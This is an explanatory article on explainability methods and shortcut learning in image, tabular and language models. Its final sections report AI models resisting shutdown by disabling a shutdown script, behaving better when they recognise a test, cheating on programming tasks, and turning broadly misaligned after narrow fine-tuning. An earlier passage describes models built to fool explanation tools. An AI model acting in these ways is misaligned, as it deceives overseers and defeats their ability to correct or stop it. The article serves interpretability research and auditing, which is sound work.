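*Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025) reports discouraging results from a newer, small experiment. Weber gave 21 people, two-thirds of them computer science students, a model of California house prices. Weber had altered the income figures for a quarter of the expensive homes and swapped the names of two features, longitude and number of households. Participants reported high confidence in the model and considered the explanations plausible, but only two found a fault using SHAP, and one using LIME. More experienced developers in a related survey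 were more positive about the tools, and Weber suggests that these developers may use the tools to confirm what they already suspect.

### Deliberate manipulation

Someone can also build a model to fool an explanation method. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, which often look different from real ones. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a model can use this difference to discriminate on real cases while giving unbiased outputs on the artificial ones, so that its explanations show no sign of the discrimination.

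This is a serious problem for a regulator or a customer who has to rely on the seller's explanations. It matters less to developers who explain their own model, because they have no reason to deceive themselves and can inspect the training data, the code and the outputs on real cases. They should be more careful with a model from an outside supplier.

### A pass/fail protocol

The hospital's engineers could use the following procedure before relying on an explanation method. The thresholds are reasonable starting points, not established standards, and the engineers should set them before seeing any results.

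1. **Randomise.** Score 50 X-rays, then score them again with new random samples or a barely visible change to each picture. The two rankings of regions should nearly match, which rules out noise. Then randomise all the network's weights and score the X-rays once more. Reject the method if the ranking is still nearly the same.
2. **Ablate.** On 200 X-rays, cover the top region and, separately, a random region of the same size. The top region should cause the larger fall on at least 120 of them. A useless ranking would manage that about 0.3% of the time. Repeat with a different way of covering.
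3. **Plant.** Train five networks with a planted fault and five without. Use more than one kind of fault, including one that is hard to see, such as a blur.
4. **Confirm the fault.** Look at cases where the cue is present but the label contradicts it, a check that *UNMASK* (2026) uses for text classifiers. Suppose a network reports pneumonia for 60 of 200 healthy patients with a tag and 20 of 200 without one. The rates are 30% and 10%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.2 × 0.8 × 2/200) = 0.04, and the gap is five standard errors, so the network does rely on the tag. Replace any "faulty" network that shows no such gap.
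5. **Read blind.** Give the ten networks and their explanations to an engineer who didn't train them and doesn't know the faults. The engineer must say which networks are faulty and name each fault. Allow one mistake in ten. Coin tosses would sort the networks that well only about 1% of the time.
6. **Compare.** Give a second engineer the same networks without explanations. If that engineer does just as well, the explanations have added nothing.

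The fifth step is the most important because it is the only one that tests for false alarms and unsuspected faults together. If the reader finds the tags but misses the blurs, the team can still use the method to look for tags, but must test for blur directly, for instance by blurring the background of some X-rays and checking whether the output changes. Because results vary with the task and the type of data, the team should repeat the procedure before using the method on a very different model.

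## Finding shortcuts in image and tabular models

People who look at a handful of heat maps rarely notice a shortcut they didn't already suspect, as the tests with planted faults showed. Engineers have a better chance if they compute thousands of explanations and look for patterns:

1. Compute an explanation for every available case, one class at a time.
2. Group the cases whose explanations are alike.
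3. Inspect a few cases from each group, starting with small groups and those that highlight something unrelated to the task.
4. State the suspected shortcut as a prediction, such as "pasting the tag onto a healthy patient's X-ray will raise the output".
5. Edit some inputs and rerun the model to test the prediction.

Grouping heat maps matters because shortcuts can be rare. If 1% of images contain one, a random sample of 50 maps has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one example. With 300 maps the chance is 95%, but one odd map among 300 is easy to dismiss, and the chance of seeing three or more is only 58%. A set of 10,000 maps would contain about 100 examples but would take too long to review by hand. If a program groups those 100 together, an engineer can spot the pattern after opening five.

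### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced a way to do this called *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions. SpRAy has five steps:

1. **Compute heat maps.** Use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to score the pixels of every picture in one class.
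2. **Shrink them.** Add up the scores in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, so that every map becomes a list of 400 numbers. This speeds up the comparison. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. **Build a similarity graph.** Link each map to the few maps most like it, about six if there are 400 pictures.
4. **Cluster.** Let *W* be a table with a 1 for every linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let *D* be a table with each map's number of links on the diagonal. Compute the eigenvalues of *L* = *D* − *W*. The number of zeros among them equals the number of completely separate groups.
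5. **Read the clusters.** Look at the pictures and maps in each group and work out what they share.

For example, suppose three X-rays have maps that highlight the lungs, two have maps that highlight a corner, and each map is linked to all the others of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. Real groups are seldom completely separate. If one lung map is also linked to one corner map, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one is now zero, but the jump from 0.52 to 2.31 still suggests two groups. The eigenvectors (lists of numbers that go with the eigenvalues) provide coordinates that place similar maps close together, and an ordinary clustering program uses these coordinates to assign each map to a group. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes how to plot the coordinates in two dimensions so that people can see the groups.

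The program has to cluster the heat maps rather than the pictures. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered photographs of horses directly, the clusters reflected scene and colour, and nothing suspicious stood out.

### The horse classifier

They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One of their classifiers was an older type based on Fisher vectors, which summarise small patterns of light and dark across a picture. SpRAy sorted that classifier's heat maps for horse pictures into four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping course. The other two highlighted a copyright tag near the bottom of the picture, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, because they came from the same horse-themed website. Researchers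 had used the collection as a benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

The researchers confirmed the shortcut by editing pictures. Removing the tag from a horse picture stopped the classifier from detecting a horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow made it detect one. Removing the tag had almost no effect on a neural network trained for the same task. The two models had nearly the same average precision for horses (80.5% and 81.6%), so the benchmark scores did not reveal that one of them relied on the tag.

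The researchers already knew about the tag from looking at individual heat maps, so this case shows only that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. Aeroplanes were a better test because the researchers had looked through the neural network's heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing a problem with aeroplanes. SpRAy separated out a small group of aeroplane maps that highlighted the top and bottom edges. To make the pictures square, the researchers had filled the gaps by repeating the pixels at the border, which left plain blue strips above and below planes in flight. Filling the strips differently or cropping the picture lowered the network's aeroplane score, and filling them with random noise lowered it most. The network still relied mainly on the plane itself, so this was a smaller fault than relying on the horse tag.

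### Pneumonia and hospital markers

The tagged X-rays in the hospital example resemble a real case. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays.

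A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The first figure is misleading because ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, would have given an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone.

So the pooled network scored lower in Indiana mostly because its score elsewhere was inflated. In Indiana it did better than networks trained only on NIH data (0.725) or only on Mount Sinai data (0.756), although Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases and all these figures are uncertain.

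A second experiment gives better evidence that the shortcut can do harm. Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
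| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network did better on familiar hospitals and, on the whole, worse in Indiana.

To find out how a network could recognise the hospital, the researchers trained one to do only that. It was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. Its heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

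Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the risk either. Another network told Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and one type stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked back at the images.

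### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) points out that many of these groups had taken their positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

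They trained networks in the same way, with 408 positive X-rays collected from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The networks did very well on held-back X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative examples came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem. Performance also fell when X-rays counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so the hospitals' different definitions of a positive case are less likely to explain the fall.

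Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the picture and the patient's shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of the markers and shoulders by editing X-rays. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative one (multiplying the odds by about a million) and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the output for the negative X-ray as much, and none lowered the output for the positive one as much. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of another negative X-ray raised the log-odds by 6.57. These results come from a few individual pictures, so they don't show how much the markers mattered on average.

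### Generated counterfactual images

A heat map can only highlight parts of the existing image. DeGrave and colleagues also trained one generator to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and another to do the reverse. They trained each generator against a network that learned to distinguish its images from real ones. To keep the generators from drawing a different patient, the training also required that converting an X-ray and then converting it back restore the original.

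The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of COVID-19. They also added or removed markers and changed the brightness at the borders. The classifiers usually assigned the redrawn X-rays to the new class, so the generators must have changed most of what the classifiers relied on.

This doesn't show which changes mattered. The generators learned the differences between two sets of pictures, and a classifier might use only some of those differences, so engineers still need to make one edit at a time. The method is also slow. Each generator took about a week to train on one graphics card, while a classifier took five hours.

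*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a more direct approach, in which a program looks for a minimal change to an image that flips a particular model's decision. If the program changes the decision on an X-ray from "healthy" to "pneumonia" by drawing a tag, engineers have a suspected shortcut and a first test of it, though they should still check that nothing else in the image changed. Failing to find a shortcut this way is weak evidence that none exists, because the program may be unable to draw subtle cues such as scanner noise.

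### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many developers now build image classifiers on top of a *foundation model*, which has already learned from a huge collection of pictures to turn each picture into a list of numbers. They train only a small classifier on those numbers. If the foundation model responds too strongly to an irrelevant feature, many classifiers built on it can have the same fault.

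There is no class score to explain at this stage, so *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) explains why a model treats two pictures as similar. If the model turns the pictures into the lists of numbers *a* and *b*, their similarity is *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …. *BiLRP*, the paper's method, scores how much each region of a picture contributed to each number, and multiplies the scores for every pair of regions across the two pictures. Suppose two X-rays both have the list (2, 1), where the 2 comes entirely from a written label and the 1 from the lungs. Their similarity is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, of which the pair of labels accounts for 4.

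They applied this to PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. In the examples they show, it treated pairs of X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because both images had text on them. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It was right about every NIH X-ray in the test set, but it reported COVID-19 for 10 of the 25 COVID-negative X-rays (40%) from the other source. With so few X-rays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, but even 20% would be a serious problem.

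*How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from the researchers' own institute, BIFOLD, traces the fault to CLIP, the general model that developers adapted to make PubMedCLIP. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, and writing in a picture is often a good clue to its caption. Kauffmann and colleagues tested this with a classifier that used CLIP to tell eight kinds of truck apart. Adding the same logo to every picture lowered the classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%, while the accuracy of a network trained with labels fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%.

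Other foundation models had different faults. In Barlow Twins, which learns by matching differently cropped copies of the same picture, the similarity between fish photographs came mostly from the people holding the fish. Accuracy at telling 16 kinds of fish apart fell from 83.1% to 75.6% when all the pictures included people. Because faults differ between foundation models, a team can't assume an audit of one applies to another.

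### Shortcuts spread over the whole picture

Heat maps show where in a picture the evidence a model uses is located, but not what that evidence is, so they are least useful for shortcuts that affect the whole picture, such as noise, contrast or a colour tint. The scores for these shortcuts may be spread thinly across the picture, leaving SpRAy with no distinctive shape to group.

One remedy is to explain the output in terms of levels of detail instead of pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues rewrote each picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to very fine detail, and converted it back. This leaves the model's output unchanged, but lets LRP score each level of detail.

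They tested this on a simple program that inspects factory products and raises an alarm when a picture differs too much from pictures of sound products. Its pixel maps mostly highlighted real defects, with some faint scores in the background. The new scores showed that much of the background signal came from very fine detail, which suggested that the program would be sensitive to how the factory shrinks its photographs. When the researchers switched to a better shrinking method, which smooths out fine noise, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%, because less noise lowered the anomaly scores of all products, including the faulty ones. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found that every such detector it examined relied on the wrong features in at least some cases.

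Engineers can also check a dataset for one property at a time. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers built to detect a single kind of shortcut. If such a classifier can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the shortcut is present in the data. The tests found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a popular public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals assembled. A clean result covers only the properties tested, and a given model may not use a shortcut that is present in the data. To check the model itself, engineers can blur, brighten or compress whole images and see how much the output changes.

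### Tabular models

The same search works on tables, with a row of SHAP values in place of each heat map. Suppose the payments company has a case-number field that staff fill in after a customer complains. In old records the field predicts fraud very well, but it is always empty when a new payment arrives. If the field adds 3.0 to the log-odds of 1% of payments and nothing to the rest, its average SHAP value is 0.03, and it will rank near the bottom by overall importance. Grouping the payments by their SHAP values would put that 1% together, and the company could confirm the problem by emptying the field and rerunning the model.

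Tabular columns have names, so an analyst can see what the evidence was as well as where it was. The analyst still has to recognize that a column is suspicious, as with asthma in the pneumonia data. Edits also need more care, because changing one column can create an impossible case, such as a two-year-old account with a ten-year payment history.

Researchers can check for shortcuts by measuring accuracy within groups that share an obvious cue, as Zech and colleagues did within each hospital. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* describes models that were meant to identify the mutations that drive cancer but had instead learned to recognise genes known to be involved in cancer. Such a model can look accurate on a mixed list of genes but be of little use to a researcher comparing two mutations in the same gene. *Chemical and biological language models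 in molecular design* reports a similar problem in networks that predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. Control calculations and explanations showed that the networks mostly remembered similar drug molecules.

### Starting from the errors

Engineers can often find a shortcut without explanations. They group labeled test cases by hospital, scanner, age or any other recorded detail and compare the error rates. This takes minutes and requires only the model's outputs, so it is worth trying first. For example, the PubMedCLIP classifier's false alarms show up as soon as someone separates the two sources of X-rays. If there are no recorded details, engineers can look for patterns among the mistakes. Delzer and Bender describe Just Train Twice, a method that first trains a weaker model and treats the cases it gets wrong as likely members of neglected groups.

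A search through many subgroups will produce false leads. If a team compares 200 subgroups and accepts any difference that chance would produce 5% of the time, it should expect about ten false leads even if the model has no fault. Even a real difference may not come from a shortcut. In the PASCAL photographs, the neural network found horses more reliably when the picture included a hurdle, but its heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, not the hurdle. This is probably because a horse photographed from the front in mid-jump is easy to recognise.

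Error rates are least useful for finding a shortcut when it works throughout the test data, or when nobody has recorded where it appears. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared their two classifiers class by class and found the largest differences for birds, dogs and sheep. The results for horses, boats and aeroplanes looked normal, although the older classifier relied on copyright tags for horses and on water for boats. Anyone who had listed the tagged pictures would have seen that the older classifier missed more of the untagged horses, but nobody makes such a list without already suspecting the tags.

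Testing at another hospital can fail for the same reason. Zech and colleagues warn that a network meant to detect a collapsed lung may learn to detect the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Doctors everywhere use these tubes, so the network could look accurate at every hospital and still miss the condition in patients who don't have a tube yet. A heat map is more useful here, because a tube is easy to see once the map highlights it.

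## Finding faults in large language models

A heat map can reveal that a network relies on a chest tube because the tube is visible in the X-ray, but faults in a large language model often don't correspond to anything in the input. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model a little further, on a small set of examples that gave wrong advice about car maintenance. When someone then asked the model for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

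An attribution for that answer might well give high scores to "money" and "quick". But the ordinary GPT-4o suggests freelance work in response to the same words, so the words alone can't explain the difference.

Word scores still help when the cause is in the prompt, as with the trolley problem that misled a model because it resembled the familiar version. They help less when training has changed how the model responds to almost everything, and developers then have to look inside the model to find the cause. Some of the relevant concepts also aren't located in particular words. Wang and colleagues found parts of GPT-4o's internal activity that tracked properties of whole passages, such as sarcasm, and the words where this activity was strongest had no obvious connection to those properties.

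### Sparse autoencoders

For each token, every layer of a transformer passes on a list of numbers, *h*, often thousands long. A single number in the list is usually hard to interpret. The standard explanation is *superposition*, the theory that a model uses more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron is involved in many concepts.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites *h* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

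*z* = ReLU(*Wh* + *c*)

*ĥ* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₘdₘ* + *b*

Here *zᵢ* is the activity of unit *i*, and *dᵢ* is that unit's direction, a list as long as *h*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches most units off. Training adjusts *W*, *c*, *b* and the directions to minimise the average, over a great deal of text, of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *zₘ*)

The first term is the squared error in reconstructing *h*. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by *λ*. Developers keep every direction at length 1 because the network could otherwise avoid the penalty with long directions and tiny activities.

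Suppose *h* is (3, 4), *λ* is 0.1, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can together reconstruct *h* exactly with activities of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 0.7. The third can reconstruct it alone with an activity of 5, for a penalty of 0.5, so training favours the single unit. An activity of 4.95 would be slightly better, because it reduces the penalty by 0.005 and adds only 0.0025 in error. The penalty therefore makes activities slightly too small, which is one reason that newer designs replace it. TopK autoencoders, for example, keep a fixed number of the most active units and switch off the rest.

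The training objective doesn't require units to mean anything to people. Researchers read the passages that activate a unit most and write a label for it, or ask a language model to do so. These labels can be misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes how a unit that seemed to mean "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to God. The dictionary may also be incomplete. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from features they had chosen, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

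### Steering and ablation

Developers can test a label by changing the model's activity and letting the model continue. To *steer* the model, they add a multiple of the unit's direction, replacing *h* with *h* + *αdᵢ*. To ablate the unit, they subtract its contribution, replacing *h* with *h* − *zᵢdᵢ*. If a unit causes a fault, steering towards it should produce the fault in a sound model, and ablating it or steering away from it should reduce the fault in the faulty model.

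Steering has the same weakness as painting black squares on X-rays, because a large enough change can make any model misbehave. Developers should therefore also steer the model in random directions at the same strength for comparison, and check that it still writes coherent text. Wang and colleagues limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

### Attribution graphs

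An SAE shows which units are active at one layer, but not how they lead to the output. An *attribution graph* traces the influence of units on one another for a single prompt. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the current version in 2025, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied it to a case where researchers already knew how the model worked. The method has five steps:

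1. **Build a replacement model.** Train sparse units to imitate what the neurons in each layer compute, then put these units in place of the neurons.
2. **Fix the details for one prompt.** Run the original model, and record where each attention head looks and how far the imitation is from the real output at every layer. Add both to the replacement model, which then gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
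3. **Compute the connections.** With attention fixed, one unit affects the next through multiplication and addition alone. The influence of unit *s* on unit *t* is the activity of *s* times the total weight of the paths between them.
4. **Prune.** Remove units and connections that contribute little to the output.
5. **Test.** Ablate or steer the remaining units in the original model.

In an example from Anthropic, a model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed activity for "Dallas" leading to activity for "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" activity with activity for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". If a model gave a wrong capital, a developer could use such a graph to see whether it had picked the wrong state or the wrong city for the right state.

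The corrections in the second step can hide a lot. Without them, Anthropic's largest replacement model for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The researchers also reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When error terms make up a large part of a graph, the cause of a fault may be in those terms, which nobody can interpret.

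Because these graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they can show that a head copied "Texas" from an earlier word but not why the head attended to that word. Gao and colleagues point to this problem, and add that the connections between units are noisy when researchers calculate them for all prompts at once, so each prompt needs its own graph. An earlier method based on SAEs had produced circuits with thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of connections, far too many for a person to check.

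### Counting brackets

Gao and colleagues avoided replacement models by training transformers with very few connections, which take far more computing than ordinary ones. One of their circuits shows how an internal explanation can lead a developer to a fault nobody had noticed.

The task is to finish a list in Python code. If the list is flat, the model should close it with one bracket. If it is a list inside another list, the model should use two. The circuit works in three steps:

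1. Each opening bracket activates a detector.
2. An attention head averages the detector's value over all the text so far.
3. A second attention head compares the average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, the model closes two brackets.

An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector equals 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15:

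| Text | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Brackets the model closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | One |
| Short nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | Two |
| Long nested list | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 15 | 3 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit, then confirmed them in the sparse model with all its connections in place. The errors tracked the fall in the averaged signal as lists got longer. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

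The researchers learned from the circuit which of endless possible tests to try, though anyone could have found this fault without an internal explanation by testing long lists. The dense models' errors matter most to a developer because people use dense models. These errors don't prove that the dense models also average their brackets, because a different mechanism could fail on the same lists.

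Gao and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks that translate each model's activity into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark into the signal for a single one. They then translated this change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers and both tasks were very simple, so it is unclear how well this would work for a fault in a large model.

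### A bad persona

The GPT-4o model that recommended bank robbery has a fault called *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Other researchers discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security holes. Wang and colleagues reproduced it with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and mathematics, using 6,000 examples for each. They measured misalignment with 44 prompts and used another copy of GPT-4o to identify answers that were malicious or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

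To find the cause, they compared the model's activity before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million units on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from its original training.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts and selected 1,000 units whose average activity had risen strongly.
3. They steered the original model towards each of the 1,000 units and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.
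4. They read the texts that activated those ten units most.

The unit with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" unit, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by assigning it a character to play. Several other units responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, and those characters also behave badly in other ways.

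The third step alone would be weak evidence, because anyone who tries 1,000 units and keeps the ten most harmful will end up with harmful ones. Steering away from the same units also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, including models trained on different topics, which is more convincing. The units also had different effects. Steering towards the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering towards a unit for satire did.

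Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar results in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened units for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened units related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Steering towards a single unit made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering misaligned models returned their rate of misaligned answers to nearly normal. The explanation therefore isn't specific to GPT-4o or OpenAI's autoencoder.

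Wang and colleagues also tested whether the toxic persona unit could give an early warning. They mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, always 6,000 in total. The unit's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples (300) were bad. The misalignment score was still zero at that point, and became positive at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. In another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, the unit was more active than usual even though the model scored zero on the 44 prompts. Other tests showed that this model had become more deceptive.

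This case was easy in some respects, because the researchers already knew what the fault was, could reproduce it at will, and were comparing two models separated by a short period of training. A developer who doesn't know what to look for can't run the third step, because they have no known bad behaviour to measure. To see how far such a developer might get, Wang and colleagues ranked the units again using only the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona and three sarcasm units were all in the top 100. Someone willing to read 100 descriptions would have come across them, but would also have had to recognise which ones mattered.

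The researchers also produced the same fault in a reasoning model, which writes out its thoughts before it answers. The phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in those thoughts, so reading them would have suggested a similar explanation without an autoencoder.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an exercise that put researchers in much the same position as a developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a model. According to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one group fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it. The essay lists this among the successes of SAEs, which helped to extract the goal.

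But in an online discussion of DeepMind's research, Marks acknowledged that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording, had been a good alternative to SAEs in the exercise. Understanding a model's training data without looking inside the model had been easier than expected. A developer who has the training data should therefore search it first. Internal methods are more useful to someone who doesn't have it, such as a company fine-tuning another developer's model.

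The hidden goal in the exercise was also planted, and planted faults tend to be easier to find than accidental ones, so success is only weak evidence that accidental faults can be found.

### Diagnosing released models

Anthropic had to diagnose a naturally occurring fault while preparing to release Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to DeepMind's essay, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. This was less reassuring than it looked, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

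To find out how it would behave otherwise, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a *steering vector*. Developers can compute one without an SAE by averaging the model's activity over two sets of prompts and taking the difference:

*v* = average *h* on prompts that look like tests − average *h* on prompts that don't

While the model took the tests, Anthropic's team subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8%.

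The 8% is only a rough estimate of how the model would behave with real users, because the steering only partly removed its awareness of being tested and the result depends on the strength of the steering. But the estimate was enough to show the team that the original 0% was misleading. This is a good use of an approximate internal method, because reading the model's answers couldn't have shown how it would act if it believed the situation was real.

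Many faults in released models need much less. DeepMind's team investigated why its Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. While solving mathematics problems on a computer, the model received a message that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script so that it could finish, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

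The researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning, which showed that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down before it had finished. They edited the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model then always complied. They therefore didn't try the more elaborate methods they had planned to use if necessary.

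### When simpler methods do as well

DeepMind's team had come to favour simple methods after a disappointing year. It spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, mostly by reducing the error in reconstructing a model's activity. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) then asked whether SAEs were better than existing tools for the practical job of detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful, including when the request is disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

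The alternative was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in *h*, using weights learned from labeled examples. The researchers expected a classifier that used only a few SAE units to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. They trained both on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with kinds of disguise that hadn't appeared in training. They ran the prompts through Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

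The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE unit did worse. With five or more units, the SAE classifier almost matched the probe on familiar prompts but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAE further on conversations helped but didn't close the gap.

The SAE did help the researchers find a flaw in their own data. By looking at which units distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, they discovered that the two sets had different formatting, such as brackets at the end of a prompt. A classifier could have used this difference as a shortcut, so they removed it before the comparison. The linear probe's good result therefore depended partly on the SAE. Even here, simpler methods may be enough. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that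 they could identify accidental correlations and poor-quality data about as well without SAEs. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers worked hard on an alternative, and then the advantage disappeared.

Marks disputes what the harmful-intent test shows. Even if an SAE divided a model's activity perfectly into concepts, a classifier built on a few of its units might not generalise much better to unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe. He argues that the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thinks internal explanations are most valuable when nobody can collect examples that separate the fault from legitimate behaviour. For instance, it may be hard to find data that distinguishes a model that states its own beliefs from one that states its user's.

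That is a reasonable objection, but a convincing case has been hard to find. Marks and colleagues used SAE units to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender, without any gender labels. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too.

Smith and colleagues became less enthusiastic about improving SAEs, though they still recommend them for exploring unexplained failures. In its later essay, DeepMind's team proposes that researchers judge any internal method by a *proxy task*, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. The team suggests spending a few days on prompts, steering and probes before trying anything complicated.

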